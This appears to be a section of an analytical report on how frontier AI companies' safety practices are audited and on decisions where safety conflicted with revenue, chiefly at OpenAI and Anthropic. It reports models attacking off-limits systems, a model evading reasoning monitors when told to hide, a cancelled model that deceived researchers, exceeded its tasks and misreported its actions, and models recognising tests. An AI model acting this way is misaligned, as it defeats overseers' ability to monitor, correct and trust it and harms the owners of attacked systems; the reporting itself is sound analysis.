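Other companies have defended the practices that auditors mark down. Cohere says in its framework that it leaves out risks such as self-replicating AI because research on them lacks mature methods. SaferAI scores that choice mainly as a gap in coverage, so part of Cohere's low score reflects a disagreement about which risks are real. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment.

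Some companies had already published accounts of how they were meeting the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of them. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. The researchers gave Meta credit for public reporting, but counted information sharing only when a company shared more than it had made public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

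Five of the nine companies in the Safety Index completed the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the rising participation "shows that they care". Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, which gave the companies a simpler reason to take part.

### How far the rankings agree

The table includes every company that appears in at least two of the assessments and has a published framework.

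| Company | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Framework text (SaferAI) | AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
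| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |

The rankings are similar. For the eight companies in both of the first two columns, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top two in all three assessments. The scores are much less comparable, because 80% for evidence of keeping broad promises and 34% for a detailed policy measure different things on different scales.

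The audits disagree most clearly about Google and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. The Safety Index puts Google well ahead, partly because it also counts research and other practices. But its panel also graded Google's framework higher, at C to Meta's C-, even though the institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drawn on its evidence for that part of the index.

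Because they share this material, the two assessments also do not independently confirm each other. All three rely heavily on public documents, so companies that publish a lot tend to do well in each. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, or verify what companies report.

Disclosure is worth rewarding because outsiders can't check a secret safeguard, but it may become less useful as models improve. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that opening a company's records does not restore oversight if its models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. A company could then publish honest, detailed results that are wrong and still receive a good grade for transparency.

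The assessors have their own views and connections, which they mostly disclose. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. The White House audit has less of this problem because its items use words the companies agreed to, though the researchers still had to decide what those words required.

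### What the scores can show about commercial pressure

None of the assessments measures how much competition a company faces or what a safety measure costs it. Anthropic and OpenAI score best despite being among the companies racing hardest, so competition does not simply lower scores. They may care more about safety, or they may just have more staff to write policies and more outsiders demanding them.

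Companies further from the frontier wrote the best provision on 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may make promises more easily when they are under less pressure to carry them out. For example, G42 can easily promise yearly outside audits of its compliance if its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold soon.

Individual items give a better idea of how commercial incentives affect companies' behavior. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, which doesn't directly bring in customers. But companies scored only 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although they have good reason to advertise the rewards they offer. Cost, neglect or fear of bad publicity could explain that result.

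A better test would score one company repeatedly on the same items and compare changes in its scores with the timing of its product launches. SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that it can track such changes. xAI published a weaker framework the month after it released Grok 4. This is the most suggestive case so far, but the scores cannot show whether xAI rewrote the framework to protect the product.

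## Decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted

A company can earn a good audit score largely through inexpensive provisions. Decisions to delay, restrict or cancel a product are better evidence of whether safety governs its conduct, because they can reduce its sales. To interpret such a decision, an outsider needs to know which rule applied, what the company gave up, who could check its account, and what else might explain the choice. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best-documented case, because it published its reasoning at each stage.

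### OpenAI slows down Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. It had come to this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than "High".

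When a model reaches the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards the model needs. Work may continue on models that OpenAI only expects to reach that level, but they need extra protection during development.

When OpenAI wrote those rules in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, but it didn't do so in time. On August 18, eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company therefore had to decide what counted as adequate protection while its plans for a valuable model depended on the answer.

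| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, after its models attacked Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
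| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) connects this pause to the Hugging Face attack, not to the Critical threshold. OpenAI held back the larger run for longer while it set higher standards for the training environment. The framework may therefore have caused less of the slowdown than the August 7 announcement suggests.

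Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when Astra became a Critical model. The company never halted all development. Astra training and testing that already met the new security requirements continued, as did smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the duty to halt began on August 7, OpenAI broke the rule unless it had already specified the missing standards. If the duty began only with the formal decision that Astra was Critical, the rule may not have required a halt, because OpenAI announced that decision together with its finding that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI decides when a model has crossed a threshold, so in practice it also decides when it must halt development.

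### The safeguards that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

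For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard tasks and measured how often they attacked off-limits systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, checks its actions and stops tasks that look unauthorised.

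These results show a large improvement over the previous model, but they can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. OpenAI records the thresholds in an internal Safeguards Report, and its public announcement gives test results without them, so outsiders can't tell how 91.5% compares with the required level. The figure also doesn't mean that 8.5% of real attacks would succeed, because the model's refusals are only one layer of protection.

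OpenAI later qualified some of the test evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the card's change log, the company added an explanation six days after the release of how the test based on Hugging Face related to Astra's training. It also warned that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

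A more serious limitation of OpenAI's strengthened monitoring is that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, as the company's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on the day of the release. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

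This is a good example of a company disclosing facts against its interest. It also shows that the framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is open to interpretation. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring, but someone who expects the most dangerous models to be the ones that behave well in tests would conclude the opposite from the same results.

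### Who could check the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Under the framework, nobody outside the company has formal power to stop a release, although OpenAI promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities.

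The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the Financial Times is right, the reorganisation did not prevent OpenAI from giving Astra its highest risk rating a few weeks later.

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released by OpenAI in November, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but the institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

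The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Its report therefore supports OpenAI's judgement that Astra was dangerous, but has little bearing on whether the safeguards were good enough for release. It also appeared three months after the release, too late to affect the decision.

### What the delay cost and why OpenAI accepted it

OpenAI has not said how much the delay cost, though *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August, which is about $3 billion over the 27 days between the first announcement and the release. Assuming Astra would otherwise have been ready on August 7 and would have raised revenue by 10% immediately, the delay cost about $300 million in sales. This is a rough upper estimate, because the model still needed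 testing and new products usually take time to attract customers.

Some of the commercial drawbacks are ongoing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. The company also accepted a less convenient product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described isolated testing environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as part of how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI would have had little reason to keep these measures after the release if it had wanted only good publicity from a short pause.

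OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the training pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk slowing down first. But OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Its acceptance of a delay of a few weeks does not show that it would accept a delay of six months.

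Several commercial reasons could also explain the delay. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, and a second attack during preparations for a share sale would probably have cost far more than a late release. In June the Trump administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small set of approved partners, the first such request to an American developer before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had reason to expect a stronger government response if it rushed out a more capable model.

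OpenAI may also have wanted publicity. It presented Astra as the start of the "AGI era" two days after declaring it Critical, and planned to offer it to ordinary paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the paused training. Fear of another accident explains the pause well, but that fear is partly a safety motive. The Astra case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done the same if nothing had gone wrong in July.

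### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to launch the new model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards.

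Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, identified two tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

No published threshold clearly required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and a more deceptive model isn't necessarily more capable. The framework does require safeguards against a misaligned model at high levels of capability, and in August OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. But it had not published a rule requiring a new model to behave at least as well as the old one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though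 it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of declines on other measures.

Both decisions may follow from one consistent principle. OpenAI regards a model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, so it could consider a decline in behaviour more serious than a decline in monitorability. If so, OpenAI could state the principle in advance, which would make its next decision easier to check.

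Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than it first appears. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna had just launched, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI therefore went without a new flagship for a few weeks, although it also lost some of what it had spent training GPT-6.1.

Safety and revenue also conflicted less here than with a model that could help someone attack a power station. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts will notice if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might cancel such a product to protect its reputation. Still, OpenAI could have released the model with more monitoring, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, and a company looking for an excuse to launch would probably have done so. The cancellation is moderate evidence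 that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI.

OpenAI had delayed a release for more tests before, but it had little revenue to lose by waiting because it was giving the model away. In July 2025, Altman postponed the model, whose weights anyone would be able to download, and wrote that he did not know how long the extra work would take. The Decoder (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, explained that OpenAI could not withdraw such a model once it was public. OpenAI released the model in August.

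### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026, five months before Astra's release, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this, so nobody could have held the company to a rule if it had chosen not to restrict the model.

The cost of the restriction is hard to estimate, because Anthropic was short of computing power and might not have been able to serve many more customers. It earned $11.6 billion in the quarter that began that month, so the restriction did not cause an obvious commercial setback. Anthropic later released a newer Mythos model, which is consistent with the company having been cautious, waiting for more data-centre capacity, or both.

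OpenAI's phased release of Astra may be better evidence for the race to the top than companies copying one another's safety policies. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that the release resembles Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. If OpenAI limited a profitable product because Anthropic had shown that this was possible, then Anthropic influenced its rival's release decisions as well as its written policies. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that one decision caused the other, because OpenAI also had its own framework, a recent accident and a government request to consider, and the general restriction on Astra was much shorter than the one on Mythos.

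### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep military contractors from using its products in defence work. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge granted an injunction in March.

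Anthropic applied its own policy on how customers may use its models to a powerful customer that was threatening to punish it. Its defence contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The risk to its business with defence contractors was larger and harder to predict. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the following months, so the damage appears to have been limited. Its leaders did not know that when they refused, so the losses they expected are better evidence of their motives than the actual losses.

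Outsiders can also check this case better than a decision about a model's launch, because the department had a strong reason to dispute Anthropic's account and a judge heard both sides. When a developer announces that it has delayed a model for safety, usually no opponent has seen the same documents.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse, though these would not make the refusal insincere. Many of its employees joined because of its stated values, and it could have lost staff and customers by agreeing to domestic surveillance.

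The dispute was still going on September 3, when the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, the same day OpenAI released Astra. Semafor presents the ban as part of the scrutiny that followed Mythos's capabilities, so not all of the business Anthropic lost through it should be attributed to its refusal of the two uses. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will keep some limits under pressure, but weaker evidence that it would delay its best model, because it could refuse two uses and still sell the same model to everyone else.

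### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Promises to spend money on safety are hard to enforce when a company doesn't publish its accounts. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years.

The pledge was less generous than a promise of 20% of OpenAI's total computing power would have been, because the total was growing quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the pledge would still be for 20 units, or 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't explain how outsiders could check whether the team had received its share, or which research would count towards it.

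Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly denied the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders had resigned. The company could argue that other groups were doing related work and that three years of the four-year period remained. But if the team was waiting for chips while OpenAI used them to build and run products, safety and revenue conflicted directly, and OpenAI favored revenue.

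OpenAI could have kept the promise without delaying anything. Each refusal of the team's requests could be a sensible decision about which project needed scarce chips that week. A company can break a large promise this way without anyone deciding to. Publishing how many chip-hours the team received each quarter would have exposed the shortfall early.

The 20% in OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs is unrelated to this pledge. Monitoring protects systems OpenAI already runs, while the superalignment team was supposed to solve a problem that more capable systems would pose later. Spending on monitoring is easier to defend inside a company because the product may depend on it.

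### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release, but some had less than a week with newer models. People who had done the tests blamed competition and the pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI argued in its defence that automated tests made the process more efficient. It made the same case in the framework it published a few days after the report, writing that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It said it would run automated tests on every model the framework covers and use slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside experts, to check whether the automated results were reliable.

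This is a plausible reason to spend less time on each model, especially when it differs little from the last one. It doesn't help with dangers that take people time to find. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out. It sets no minimum period for testing, so a company can shorten the tests without breaking a rule or announcing a change.

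The Astra decision shows that OpenAI can still lengthen its tests when it has a specific reason for alarm. But its ordinary schedule may be too short to uncover such a reason, because short tests are most likely to miss the abilities that would justify longer ones.

At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on its significant new public models, including their safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but published the first document describing the model's safety tests about three weeks later, and critics said the document lacked detail. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

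Google maintained that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the March version was experimental. Calling it experimental weakened the promise, because millions of people could use the model just as they would a finished one. The delay doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but Google could have kept its promise by finishing a document sooner or launching three weeks later. It did neither, which gives outsiders little reason to expect it to make a larger sacrifice for safety.

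OpenAI published its documents for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed several benchmark results within about a day. Later in the month it also corrected Astra's results on a medical test, which it had configured wrongly. OpenAI recorded the medical correction openly in the system card's log, which is better than leaving a known error in place. Repeated corrections still suggest that it prepared the documents in a hurry, and some customers will have chosen the model based on the first figures.

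### What Anthropic says it has given up

Amodei makes the strongest general claim about such decisions. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He supports this with a link to a post on X. The essay itself doesn't list the decisions, but he has given some examples on other occasions.

The earliest of these decisions was in 2022, when Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Amodei has said the company held Claude back because it did not want to start a race. ChatGPT then became the best-known AI product in the world. Anthropic could have lost an enormous amount of revenue by waiting, but nobody can calculate how much, because it was a small company with little computing power and might not have been able to serve so many users. The safety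 benefit was probably brief, since OpenAI's launch started the race a few months later.

The second example is Anthropic's 2025 decision to stop selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei has said cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. This was a serious sacrifice, since Anthropic's revenue for the first half of that year was $1.2 billion. The ban also benefited Anthropic, because it made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models and was consistent with its campaign for tighter controls on chip exports to China. A purely commercial company might have made the same choice if it feared those competitors enough, though it would have been an expensive one.

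Mowshowitz accepts part of Amodei's claim. In his reply to the essay, he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term cost, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that are not obvious. He refers readers to his earlier piece, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, for details. Outsiders may mistake a forced decision for a sacrifice. The restriction on Mythos could be a forced decision if Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release.

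*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, accusing Anthropic's leaders of misleading people and of lobbying to weaken or defeat useful regulation. It also argues that the company has to appear faithful to its values to keep its staff, so small sacrifices reveal little about what it would do "when it matters most". This objection is fair for small sacrifices but less convincing for the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic risked much more than keeping up appearances required.

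Anthropic has also sometimes chosen not to give up revenue for safety. It dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 before any rival had forced it to, and it declined to slow down in August when OpenAI did. Either decision could be right, since Anthropic's models had not hacked Hugging Face, but neither supports Amodei's claim. After OpenAI disclosed that attack, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported, which makes its confidence in August harder to defend.

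Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models could become the most expensive example. It began on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares started trading. Pausing so soon risked angering new shareholders, but Anthropic had also waited until it had raised $81 billion. The cost will depend mainly on how long the pause lasts and whether competitors overtake Anthropic in the meantime.

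The sacrifices whose cost is known total well under $1 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. They are real, and larger than most companies can point to in support of their safety claims. But they don't show that Anthropic would give up a large part of its revenue or its place at the frontier, as its original promise to pause might have required.

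### Decisions that outsiders do not see

Developers choose which of these decisions to announce, so the known cases are a biased sample. A company benefits from announcing that it delayed a release for safety, but it has no reason to disclose that managers refused a team's request for two more weeks of testing.

The decisions that outsiders know about can give a misleading picture of how often a company puts safety first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions in which safety and revenue conflict, and it chooses safety in 30 of them. It announces 24 of those 30, while outsiders learn of only 7 of the 70 in which it chose revenue, through leaks or accidents. Outsiders then know of 31 decisions, and the company chose safety in 24 of them, or 77%, compared with 30% of all 100 decisions.

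Some decisions that favoured safety also stay hidden. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model, which it has not named, after the model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. The public knows about this decision only because the model had already caused harm. Developers may have quietly abandoned other models, perhaps to avoid revealing their research to competitors. But they can usually announce a cancellation without describing the model in detail, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the bias probably still favours the companies.

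OpenAI's disclosure rules allow some of these decisions to stay private. Under its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasoning behind its decisions for major deployments. It need not disclose models it uses only internally or requests for more testing that its leaders reject, and it may shorten or redact what it does publish.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already makes written recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject. OpenAI could publish how many recommendations it received each year, how many its leaders rejected, and how many launches it postponed as a result, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. An outside assessor would need access to the underlying records to confirm that staff had not learned to recommend only what they expected their leaders to accept. For now, OpenAI's employees are best placed to know about these decisions,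 because they can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendations.

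## What insiders have said and done

Employees know which tests managers cut short and which objections managers overruled, so their accounts can fill some of the gaps in official announcements. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement about competitive pressure, has more employee signatures than any other such account. It asks the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development, but it neither asks any company to slow down nor specifies when anyone should use the tools.

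On July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's signatories equaled about a tenth of its workforce when it went public. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed.

These executives are well placed to know whether rivals affect their plans. But they also benefit from blaming competition, because that makes the government responsible for solving the problem. Signing carried little risk for Anthropic's staff, since their chief executive had signed too, though 267 people across the companies withheld their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but OpenAI paused some of its own training within weeks.

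Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The letter is evidence that its signatories would accept a commercial loss to their employers. The reported negotiations show how a rival can profit from one company's restraint.

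### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a charge repeated in the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike knew firsthand what resources his team received, and his account is supported by later reports that the team got only a small part of the computing power it was promised. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month, so he soon had an interest in OpenAI looking careless, but that interest doesn't explain the shortfall in computing power.

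Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly reaffirmed their commitment to safety in a note covered in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They wrote that delaying a release for safety work was acceptable.

That July, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* quotes the employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff. The claim is valuable because it concerns a particular event, and OpenAI could rebut it by publishing the dates when it finished testing and approved the launch.

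Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who connected the departures to the company's growing commercial focus but said he could not speak for everyone. Some staff left for reasons other than protest. Miles Brundage, for example, left in October because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his work.

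### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason not to criticise the company. Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from mentioning its existence. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

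Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is still a costly signal, because he did not know at the time that he would keep them.

In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to criticise the company. Anthropic's scaling policy has since ruled out terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

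Former employees' silence before these changes is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced in full. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after internal channels had failed.

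Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. That criticism is fair, though the signatories' complaints included confidentiality agreements. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by members of its board. Those channels help when managers are hiding a problem from the board, but much less if the board has approved the decision.

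### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even a company that wanted to act responsibly could feel forced to speed up when others cut corners. In the same week, Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). Altman's remark is stronger evidence than Adler's warning because Altman was in charge of the schedule and said he was changing it in response to a rival. It doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests to meet the new dates.

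Some resignations reveal little about how a company makes decisions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) covers his departure along with others. He wrote in general terms about a range of crises, and outsiders can't use the letter to check whether Anthropic broke a promise.

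Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed how much is at stake. He said Anthropic's staff have absorbed this but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

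Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly. He therefore had little to gain financially from his warning. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip oversight steps. Coxon's account is good evidence of his sincerity and of the mood inside Anthropic, but it gives no example of the company putting revenue first.

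Two senior employees who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both published under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates public criticism from its staff. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment, but Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier statement from Anthropic that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

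David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his departure. In The Atlantic, he argued that the main problem was OpenAI's culture of constant sprints towards the next launch, and that better rules alone would not fix it.

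His essay also challenges OpenAI's case for gradual release. He wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants safeguards closer to those of the nuclear industry. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Because he led the drafting of the company's rules, he has an obvious reason to defend them, so his view that they are not enough deserves considerable weight.

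### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers denied this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies.

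Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

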